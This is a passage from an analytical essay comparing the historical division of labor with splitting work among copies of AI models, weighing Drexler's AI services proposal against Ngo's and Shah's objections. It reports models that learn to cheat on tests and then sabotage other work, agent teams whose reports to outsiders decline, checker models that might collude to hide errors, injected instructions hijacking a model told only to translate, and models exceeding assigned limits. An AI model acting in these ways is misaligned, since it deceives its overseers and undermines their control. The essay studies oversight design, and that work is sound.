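where η is the size of the step, g₁ is the direction in which the weights have to move to raise the claims score, and g₂ is the direction that would improve the help for patients. The product g₁ · g₂ is positive if the two directions mostly agree, negative if they conflict and zero if they are at right angles. Different instructions for the two roles make the directions differ, but they don't guarantee a right angle. The developer also can't calculate g₂ without a good measure of how well the model helps patients, so the damage may go unnoticed.

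Models that learn to behave badly in narrow training can also behave badly on other tasks. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks have sometimes gone on to sabotage other work and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody rewarded them for either. When researchers tried to reproduce this with openly available models, the models consistently learned to cheat, but only some of them misbehaved more widely.

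When developers try to repair the damage with safety training that uses ordinary conversations, such a model can learn to behave well in conversation but still misbehave when it works as an agent. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward given in one role will affect only that role, or that it will affect every role where it would help.

Instructions during training can limit the spread. If the developer tells the model that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable in this exercise, the model is less likely to start misbehaving elsewhere, perhaps because it learns to exploit tests when it has permission rather than to cheat in general. This is a form of specialization by context. It takes little effort, but it works only as long as the model keeps its behavior in different contexts separate.

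Separate job titles don't separate incentives if every role gets the same reward. Agents in the Avalon teams shared one reward, and their reports to outsiders collapsed in two of the three test scenarios even as checking roles became more common. The experiment didn't include separate rewards, so it can't show whether they would have prevented this.

The more secure solution is to give the roles different weights. The developer could train an adapter for the claims role and leave the shared weights alone, much as the training method for Kimi K2.5 updates only the orchestrator. This reason for specializing the weights has nothing to do with skill, so copying doesn't remove it. But the developer has to test each adapter separately, and the patient role no longer benefits from what the model learns about claims. An adapter also can't resolve a conflict within a single role. If the claims model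 is rewarded only for the number of claims, it may still get careless with them.

A better measure would help in both cases, and copying makes one more affordable. Suppose an expert charges $50 to judge one answer to a patient. Judging 20,000 answers would cost a million dollars, which is too much to spend on supervising one clerk. But if the model then answers a billion questions, that comes to a tenth of a cent per answer. The developer could then reward both kinds of work and train one model to do them. But if the experts tend to prefer answers that merely sound reassuring, every copy will learn to reassure patients whether or not it has explained the bill.

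## Division of labor as a means of control over workers

An employer who can't measure a worker's results can watch the work itself, which is easier when each worker does only one step. In "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), Stephen Marglin argued that employers divided work finely mainly to gain control over it. In *Knowledge and Power* (1984), he again attributed the detailed division of labor more to the control it gave capitalists than to efficiency gains that everybody shared. If he is right, work can stay divided for reasons unrelated to skill, and some of those reasons might apply to copies of an AI model.

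### The merchant and the pin makers

Marglin argued that the gains Smith described don't require anyone to specialize for life, since staying at each task for a few days saves most of the switching time. He accepted that surgeons and dancers have to specialize because their skills are hard to learn, but he inferred from pin workers' wages that their operations took no special skill. Tinel quotes these arguments and examines Marglin's alternative explanation in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?* (2013).

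Marglin's argument begins with the putting-out system, in which a merchant supplied materials to people who worked at home and paid them by the piece. If each household had made finished pins, it could have sold them itself, and the merchant would have had "no essential role to play". A merchant who gave each household a single operation became the only person who could combine their work into a product to sell. Marglin compared this to the way colonial powers exploited divisions among the people they ruled. He also described a friend who worked for a sandal maker. The sandal maker taught him everything about the trade except how to buy leather. Learning that by trial and error would have cost about $1,000, which the friend didn't have, so he remained an employee.

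Tinel objects that this explanation reverses cause and effect. The craftsmen at the start of Marglin's story knew how to make the whole product, so ignorance can't explain why they accepted the merchant's terms. They lost that knowledge later, because of the division of labor. Tinel thinks they accepted because they had no other way to make a living. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, writes that many home workers were in debt to one manufacturer and couldn't easily sell to anyone else. The sandal story fits this view too, since the friend lacked money as well as knowledge.

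Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) focuses more on the twentieth century and on the separation of planning from execution. Under the engineer Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", managers collect what workers know about their jobs, plan the work in an office and issue detailed instructions. A machinist who used to decide how to cut a part now carries out a manager's decision. This makes the machinist cheaper to employ, as Babbage's principle implies, and easier to replace.

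Such an arrangement can last even if it doesn't increase output. Suppose ten households together make finished pins worth 100 shillings a week, and each pays a merchant 1 shilling to sell them. The merchant earns 10 shillings and each household keeps 9. The merchant then assigns each household a single operation. Output falls to 95 shillings, but the merchant now pays each household only 6 and keeps 35. Because the merchant earns more, the merchant will want to continue even though fewer pins are made.

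Berg recalls that the economist Paul Samuelson had asked of such arguments why, if the capitalist contributes nothing, workers don't set up for themselves and win in open competition. In the example, a household that went back to making whole pins would earn 9 shillings instead of 6. The merchant's arrangement therefore lasts only if something stops the household from doing so, such as debt or a lack of buyers. When workers can't set up for themselves, the survival of a division of labor is weak evidence of how productive it is.

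### Machines or discipline

The merchant controlled the product, but people at home still decided when and how hard to work. Marglin thought employers built factories to take over those decisions as well. His best evidence, in the part of the article reprinted in *Capital and Labour* (Nichols, 1980), comes from factories that used the same equipment as cottages. Benjamin Gott, a large Yorkshire wool manufacturer, ran his spinning and weaving rooms for 25 years without water or steam power and apparently made a good profit. Some sheds held 150 or 200 handlooms, and Marglin found no evidence that these differed from the looms in weavers' homes.

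Marglin distinguished cheaper production from more efficient production. A more efficient method produces more output from the same inputs, including the same effort. Discipline raised output by making workers work harder, which lowered the employer's costs without any improvement in technique.

The historian David Landes replied in 1986 that dividing the work did save money. He argued that setting up for a new task took significant time, that inventors could see from repeated movements which ones a machine could copy, and that employers could hire lower-paid workers for the easy steps. Babbage's wage figures for pin making support the last point. Landes accepted that employers wanted more control, but he thought working at home was so cheap that factories could beat it only with "the machines and the engines".

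Berg argues that Marglin paid too little attention to machines, which raised output and also let employers set the pace of work, and that Landes treated the direction of technology as more inevitable than it was. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, the water frame, is usually cited as needing a factory, but a replica in London's Science Museum spins well when turned by hand. One historian whom Berg quotes suspects that Arkwright licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles to keep cottagers from copying it. The machine needed a water mill at that size, so a decision about control may have created part of the technical need for factories.

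In a 2003 teaching chapter, the economic historian Gregory Clark tried to measure the effect of factory discipline by comparing factory workers with independent workers who used the same techniques in the early nineteenth century. The factory workers earned about 60% more per week but only 17% more per unit of output, so they did roughly a third more work each week (1.6 / 1.17 ≈ 1.37).

Employers paid 17% more per unit for disciplined work. The usual explanation is that factories needed everybody present at once, but Clark estimates that this would have saved a weaving mill only about 3% of wages. That is the additional cost of supervision, heating, power and stocks of half-finished cloth if the mill opened for 13.2 hours a day instead of 11 and let workers come and go, as long as they finished the same weekly amount. But if discipline made people produce more on each machine, the mill could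 spread the cost of the machines over more cloth and afford to pay up to 25% more per unit.

Workers in cotton towns could also choose among employers. The parish of Manchester alone had 182 working cotton mills in 1838. Clark (1994) concludes in *Factory Discipline* that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder", because they lacked the self-control to earn as much on their own. The wages suggest that many people preferred the factory to their other options, but not that they wanted the discipline itself, since few could get the same machines and pay without it.

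*The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory System* (Langlois, 2020) offers another reason for close supervision. Growing, predictable demand made expensive machinery worth buying, and workers had to learn unfamiliar routines to use it. Supervisors may have been teaching them as well as making them work harder.

Potteries show that an employer can have a fine division of labor without much discipline. According to Clark, a single piece could easily pass through the hands of 29 workers, yet a factory inspector reported in 1908 that the potteries had "hardly any supervision". Clark thinks discipline was weak because potters used little expensive equipment, so employers gained less from making them work longer.

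### Did dividing the work raise output?

Most of this evidence is about factories, and an employer can put people in a factory without dividing their work more finely. An American government study from 1899 allows a closer look at the division of labor itself. Its staff recorded how workers made hundreds of products by hand and by modern factory methods, and matched the two methods step by step. Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode have since digitized the records.

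*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) found that factories used steam or other power for only about half of their operations, and that this power explained between a quarter and a third of their productivity advantage over hand labor. *De-skilling* (2023), by the same researchers, reports that factory workers took, on average, 17% of the time hand workers took to do the same operation. Unpowered operations were also faster in factories, and the researchers attribute much of this to a finer division of labor.

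These results count against the strong claim that dividing work finely did not increase output. But the government staff deliberately compared the most modern factories with the most old-fashioned workshops, which differed in many ways besides the division of labor. The staff also recorded hours worked but did not measure effort. If factory workers worked harder, part of the measured gain came from discipline.

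The records also show some of what Braverman described. In 36% of the matched operations, less skilled workers did a larger share of the work in the factory than they had by hand. Mechanical power explains only 7 to 15% of this change, less than the division of labor does. Employers may have wanted the change to save on wages, to make workers easier to replace, or both, but the records don't show which.

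Jobs also don't always get narrower. Michelle Jackson, in *The Division of Rationalized Labor*, notes that an American occupational database lists sixteen main tasks for wire-drawing machine operators, including keeping track of materials, testing products and making small repairs. She argues that many other jobs have become more varied as well. Having more duties doesn't give workers more say over them, so employers can stay in charge without making jobs very narrow.

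Historians still disagree about how much of the factory's success came from better methods and how much from harder work, and about whether a less hierarchical system could have survived. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin pointed to regions where small, skilled firms used advanced techniques, as in Lyon's silk industry. Berg doubts that such firms were as independent as they seem. In Sheffield, for example, a few merchants largely dictated the lives of the small master cutlers.

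### Narrow duties for copies

The motive Marglin describes mostly disappears when one owner runs all the copies. The copies don't bargain over pay, so the owner doesn't need to keep them ignorant to get a larger share of the income. They also don't take Mondays off, unlike many of the independent workers Clark describes.

A company could still divide AI work to gain control over another company. Suppose a provider sells a hospital separate services for preparing, checking and sending bills, but keeps the orchestrator that connects them. The hospital then depends on the provider, much as a household that did only one step of pin-making depended on the merchant.

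Oversight is a better reason to divide work among copies. The hospital could let its bookkeeping copy read invoices and make small payments, but not open medical notes or change its own permissions. People can then check what the copy does against a short list of duties and easily notice anything outside it. If they don't trust the copy, they can replace it without rebuilding everything else, because its job is small.

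Drexler has long argued that people can limit what an AI system does by controlling the information and resources that cross its boundaries, even without understanding how it works inside. *Orchestrating Intelligence* applies this to orchestrators. An orchestrator must be able to request the right help, but it doesn't need all the knowledge or skills itself. Developers could therefore restrict what it learns and give it access only to selected outside resources. They could also monitor how specialists work together and limit which ones interact. Drexler thinks managing these flows of information is easier than preventing one large system from deceiving people.

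These limits have drawbacks, as they do with human workers. Suppose the bookkeeping copy needs one fact from a patient's file of 10,000 tokens. At the normal price of Claude Fable 5.2, reading the file would cost 8 cents. If it has to ask a records copy instead, it writes a 200-token request, and the records copy reads the request and the file and sends back a 300-token answer. That costs about 10.4 cents, or 30% more, and takes longer. The bookkeeping copy may also miss information that it didn't think to ask for. For example, it may send a bill for an operation that the surgeon canceled, because it can't read the file where the cancellation is recorded.

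The owner also can't withhold as much from a copy as the master withheld from Marglin's friend. A copy of a general model already contains rough information about how hospitals buy supplies and pay staff. Without access to the files, it lacks only the details specific to this hospital. Drexler would filter or rewrite the training data to restrict an orchestrator's general knowledge, but that requires training a separate model, and a capable model may infer some of what is missing.

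Drexler warns that harmless parts can create new risks in combination, and that an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could still direct enormous resources. In Marglin's account, dividing the work gave the merchant power because nobody else could combine the pieces. An orchestrating model is in the same position if it combines the work of a thousand narrow copies and no person can follow the result, even if each copy is easy to inspect. To avoid that, people have to understand the whole well enough to inspect the orchestrator's plans and to replace it.

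Narrow duties can also hide wrongdoing from the people who do the work. A clerk who fills in one line of an insurance claim may not notice that the claim is fraudulent, but a clerk who sees the whole claim might notice and refuse to send it. Narrow duties can hide wrongdoing from copies of an AI in the same way. Adding copies to check the work isn't enough if they don't tell people what they find, as the decline in reporting by the trained Avalon teams suggests.

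Critics of factories and supporters of AI oversight describe similar arrangements but judge them differently. Marglin and Braverman object because human workers lose income, skill and a say over their own lives. The case for restricting AI copies rests on the assumptions that the copies have no comparable claim to independence and that people need protection from the copies' mistakes. But the restrictions also give the owner power. An employer who replaces staff with copies limited to narrow tasks no longer depends on employees who might object to an order, so restrictions that protect the owner don't necessarily protect everyone else.

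Competition may also affect the two arrangements differently. The merchant in the example kept the work divided because dividing it earned 25 more shillings a week, even though total output fell. A hospital that restricts its copies pays for the lost efficiency but gets only part of the benefit, since some of the harm the restrictions prevent would have fallen on patients and insurers. Unless customers, insurers or regulators make the hospital bear more of that harm, it may try to save money by loosening the restrictions too far.

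## What this means for comprehensive AI services

A hospital that gives something up to restrict its AI may drop the restrictions when its competitors do. Drexler hoped safety would not depend on such sacrifices, because he expected developers to build task-focused services for ordinary practical reasons.

### The argument from 2019

Drexler argues that customers value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that these tasks take different abilities. Some abilities, such as a grasp of physics or of what people find acceptable, are useful almost everywhere, while others matter only in a few fields. No service needs all of them, so a large enough collection of services could offer customers everything that an agent with every ability could.

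He also thinks separate learning works better. Organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, so different people can learn them at the same time, and he expects something similar to hold for machines. He thought it implausible that training a single system on everything at once would produce both witty conversation and skillful driving, because AI systems then had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. Companies already divide knowledge among specialists, and he cites Smith's pin makers. He thinks a single system that did a chemical company's work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

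To explain how services could cover every task, Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of it, like a tile, and a broader service is a bigger tile. A system can represent both tasks and services as lists of numbers and pick the service with the highest cosine similarity,

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| · |k|)

where q represents the task and k a service. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the first number stands for money and the second for medicine, with a billing service at (1, 0) and a surgical planning service at (0, 1). A question about an invoice, at (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.99 with billing and 0.11 with surgery. A question about what to charge for a canceled operation might lie at (0.7, 0.7) and score 0.71 with both, so neither service fits it well. In Drexler's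 scheme, a development service fills such gaps by training new services, with broader and slower research systems behind it.

Much of this is prediction. Drexler expected services to collectively reach superhuman ability before anybody built an AGI agent. He thought people would probably still build such agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want to. He recommends that developers deliberately give AI systems bounded tasks, keep the systems that develop AI separate from the products, and use diverse systems to criticize one another's proposals. That could be good advice even if developers wouldn't follow it on their own.

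### Copied skills and divided labor

No service needs every ability, but developers have reason to build separate models only if including the unused abilities has large enough drawbacks. In the language experiments by Longpre and colleagues, covering four times as many languages took about 40% more compute per token. That increase matters, but a hospital might accept it to avoid maintaining four models. The case for a separate model is stronger in robot control.

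Drexler's argument about learning conflicts with his discussion of self-driving cars in the same report, where he stresses that machines, unlike people, can copy skills and pool experience. His argument for specialization relies on the example of companies, whose chemists and accountants can do neither. He acknowledges that people have to learn in parallel because they learn slowly and there is so much to know. Machines can learn in parallel too, but the results can go into the same weights. A developer can spread the training of one model over thousands of chips and mix chemistry with accounting throughout. Shared training eliminates the gain from specialization in Becker and Murphy's model.

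Drexler could reply that he recommends pooling only among systems with similar tasks. A thousand billing systems could then share what they learn, and so could a thousand surgical systems, while the two services stayed separate. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why billing and surgery should use different models. The reason would have to be something else, such as interference during training or the compute that a smaller model saves. How much these matter varies by subject, and studying how human workers specialize doesn't help measure it.

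Some of his examples even favor broad training. He points out that a driving system may see few children chase balls into the road, although children chase balls all the time on playgrounds. He concludes that the system should draw on a separate component that understands people. But a general model that has learned about playgrounds could use that knowledge on the road without a separate component.

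He also describes a translation model that contained thousands of small "experts" and used several of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the experts specialized without anyone assigning them roles. Division of labor can therefore be efficient inside a model. But these experts specialized in peculiarities of grammar and meaning rather than in anything like a profession, and they were trained together as parts of one system, so a customer couldn't buy one separately to do a job such as accounting.

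Services could cover all tasks, as Drexler says, whether each service is broad or narrow. But narrow services leave more tasks uncovered, and developing new services for those tasks costs money. Suppose a narrow service for a new task costs $2,000 to develop and 10 cents per use, while an existing general model costs $1 per use. The narrow service becomes cheaper only after about 2,200 uses. Unusual requests therefore tend to go to the general model, and most organizations have many kinds of unusual request.

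### A narrow task with broad knowledge

Drexler's best reply is that the task defines the service, so a translation system can know a lot about the world and still only translate. Google had already trained one model to translate 12 language pairs. It had 278 million weights, no more than Google's model for a single pair, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. If tasks define services, the proposal can easily include today's general models.

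This reply makes the proposal less predictive. If one model can count as a thousand services, then we learn little about how developers build AI from finding a thousand services in use.

The reply also weakens the safety argument. Google's model could only translate, because its developers had trained it for nothing else, so a strange input would at worst have produced a bad translation. A general model told to translate keeps all its other abilities. If the text contains instructions, the model may follow them instead of translating.

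In 2023, Drexler wrote that his report had pictured specialized systems behind specialized services, but that he had since seen a single technology, the language model, translate, answer medical questions and write code. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier, because developers can quickly adapt a general model to a focused role. He conceded that language models considerably, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified system would be harder to build. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than task-focused agents working together. Barnett's criticism that year was compatible with much of this, since he thought the core of the proposal might still be right.

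By 2025, Drexler had included large general models in his account of AI services. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he describes generality as a specialty and compares the models that coordinate the others to an aircraft's main contractor, which assembles parts from specialized suppliers.

The comparison works well for Biomni, where a language model directs databases and scientific software that do things it can't, but less well when the suppliers are language models too. An orchestrator that can divide up almost any task and judge the results can probably do many of the parts itself, so delegating makes sense only when another model is better, cheaper or free to work at the same time. In Avalon, any of the specialists could have done the CEO's job equally well.

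### Ngo's and Shah's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepted that AI services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

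Ngo gave his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He also expected that if many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks quickly, which is close to what happened with language models.

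Even if the services stayed separate, something would have to combine them. Ngo thought this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, which makes it much harder to keep within bounds than a translator. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them. Drexler might divide the overseer into bounded services too, but it would again be unclear whether the divided version could compete. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only slows the company down, and the company's owners may eventually give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

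Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report, expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power. But he thought integrated systems would gradually replace them as computing power and data grew. In image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from examples had already overtaken systems people had built from separate parts.

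Shah later distinguished two questions. The first is whether advanced AI will consist of transparent parts or be integrated and opaque, and he disagreed with Drexler about this. The second is whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals. He found it reasonable to expect that such systems would still work on bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans, although he worried that training might produce hidden goals. The rise of general models supports Shah's view on the first question but doesn't settle the second, so a developer can reject Drexler's account of how AI will be built and still follow his advice about bounded tasks.

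The disagreement continued after language models became much stronger. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) suggested that Drexler's model greatly underrates general intelligence. Drexler replied that services were a way to implement general intelligence, not a substitute for it. He accepted that language models should change people's expectations, but he wasn't persuaded that a whole society's knowledge would end up in an "undifferentiated blob of computation". He added that he had offered the services model only as a different account of where the AI safety problem would arise, not as a solution to it. Ngo's earlier assessment was similar in one respect, since he found the proposal most valuable as a research agenda and less convincing as a forecast.

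### How OpenAI divides its products

OpenAI's product range in late 2026 fits parts of both views. On November 17, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for its customers' hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Both models went into ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's developer interface the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The products serve different purposes, as Drexler's services would, but the same two models run in all of them.

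Astra and Sol are both general models, but they differ in strength and price. Sol costs a quarter as much per token. On one programming test it came within half a point of Astra for about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI promotes Astra for spreadsheets, scientific research, legal assignments and programming. The two models divide work by difficulty, as Babbage described. A developer that followed Drexler's original picture would instead sell separate models for law and science.

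OpenAI's products show that selling AI for particular tasks doesn't require narrow models. However, OpenAI is only one developer, and specialized models remain important for work such as predicting protein structures.

Drexler was right, however, that very broad ability would arrive as a commercial service, although he expected many different systems to supply it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might eventually see that earlier model as the arrival of AGI. But OpenAI develops and trains its models centrally, and customers pay for the work they request, so this is not the self-directed agent that Drexler argued against.

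### Narrow use and narrow ability

GPT-6 Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If a hospital used a copy only for bookkeeping, its weights would still contain advanced hacking skills. Safeguards and restricted permissions might stop the copy from using those skills, but a small model trained only on accounts wouldn't have them in the first place.

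Safeguards also hinder legitimate work, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI said might interfere with some security testing. A developer with separate models could leave hacking skills out of its bookkeeping model and sell a security model only to customers it had vetted.

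Drexler argued that a bounded task itself limits what a system does, because training for the task should remove anything that wastes time or resources, including plans to gain power. For example, a translation system that made such plans would translate more slowly. This is plausible for a system trained only to translate. But a general model has learned from many kinds of tasks, including long ones where persistence and getting around obstacles help, and it may apply those habits to a small job.

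OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their assigned limits when a task is very hard or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Giving a general model a bounded task therefore doesn't reliably bound its behavior, but Astra's result shows that developers can improve this a lot without making the model less capable.

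A model that has no failures on a test can still fail occasionally. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 cases in a test. A company that runs millions of copies would need a much larger test, or other evidence, to rule out failures at that rate. It would also need to know that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Checks between related models

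Drexler's recommendation relies on systems checking one another. Engineers routinely compare several designs, consult independent reviewers and have a team attack the result. Drexler thought such checks work only if the systems are diverse, and he used this point against the idea of AGI agents. He argued that several agents with the same knowledge, goals and way of deciding might be so alike that they amounted to one. The same objection now applies to services that run on a single base model.

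Barnett warned that a problem in a base model could carry over to every model that developers derive from it. How much this weakens a check depends on the share of errors that come from faults the checker has too. Suppose a billing system makes 1,000 harmful errors a year, and a checker overlooks a share m of ordinary errors and all errors that come from a shared fault. If s is the share of errors due to shared faults and k is the number of checkers, the number that get through is

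1,000 · (s + (1 − s) · m^k)

With m at 10%, the results are:

| Number of checkers | Errors missed by independent checkers (s = 0) | Errors missed by checkers with shared faults (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 550 |
| 2 | 10 | 505 |
| 3 | 1 | about 500 |

Copies are still useful as checkers, because here one copy catches 450 errors. A copy with a fresh context may notice a slip that the first copy made by chance or because it read something misleading. But adding more copies soon stops helping. Another company's models should do better, though not as well as the independent checkers in the table, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

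A checker could also collude with the system it checks by helping to hide what it finds. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including small numbers of systems, shared histories and goals, and repeated dealings in which everyone can see what the others do. An operator can remove some of these conditions by using many copies, giving each a single decision, storing no memories and showing each only what it needs. But these measures don't make copies of the same model less similar. In 2023, Drexler suggested that developers could diversify a model through prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Prompts change what a copy knows about its situation and what it has to do. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the new model can still inherit faults from the old one.

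*Orchestrating Intelligence* proposes instead that diverse models from different groups check one another. That is a better solution, and it doesn't require any of the models to be narrow. A hospital that uses one company's general model for billing could have another company's general model review the bills. The two models would probably be more independent than a billing specialist and a checking specialist fine-tuned from the same base model. The hospital wouldn't have to train anything, but it would have to pay for the second model's inference and let another company see its bills.

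### The case for a few general models

Relying on a few base models also has safety advantages. Suppose a thorough inspection of a model costs $10 million. Inspecting a hundred independently trained models would cost $1 billion, so most would probably get a much quicker look. If a hundred services shared one model instead, its developer could spend $100 million inspecting it, which is still 90% less. Regulators would have fewer companies to watch, and a correction to the model could reach every service at once. Barnett thought this easier control might roughly cancel out the danger of shared faults. That seems too confident, because it depends on whether inspectors can find the faults that matter most.

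Broad knowledge can also make a service safer. In 2019, Drexler proposed that AI systems should learn what people approve of from news, fiction, law and other records, so that they can rule out unacceptable plans. In 2023 he wrote that language models had done this, although imperfectly. A narrow bookkeeping model might process a fraudulent bill because it has learned only how bills look. A general model may recognize the fraud and why it matters, but this helps only if the model also reports it.

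A bounded task also limits harm when the model behind it has dangerous abilities. A copy that has ten minutes, one invoice and no internet access can do little damage with its knowledge of hacking. Drexler gives the contrasting example of a system with free internet access and instructions to bring as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could spread false news or crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price. The two systems could have identical weights, but the second is far more dangerous because its goal is open-ended and its access has no useful limit.

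Customers already have reason to prefer bounded tasks because they usually want a particular piece of work at a predictable price. Regulators therefore don't need to do much to promote this part of Drexler's advice, at least until companies find it more profitable to let an AI pursue open-ended goals. Independent checks cost extra, but a hospital or its insurer could decide they are worth the price. Narrow ability is harder to get, because a developer can sell a general model to almost everyone and has little reason to remove skills that some customers want. If governments want bookkeeping models that can't hack, they will probably have to require them or pay for them.
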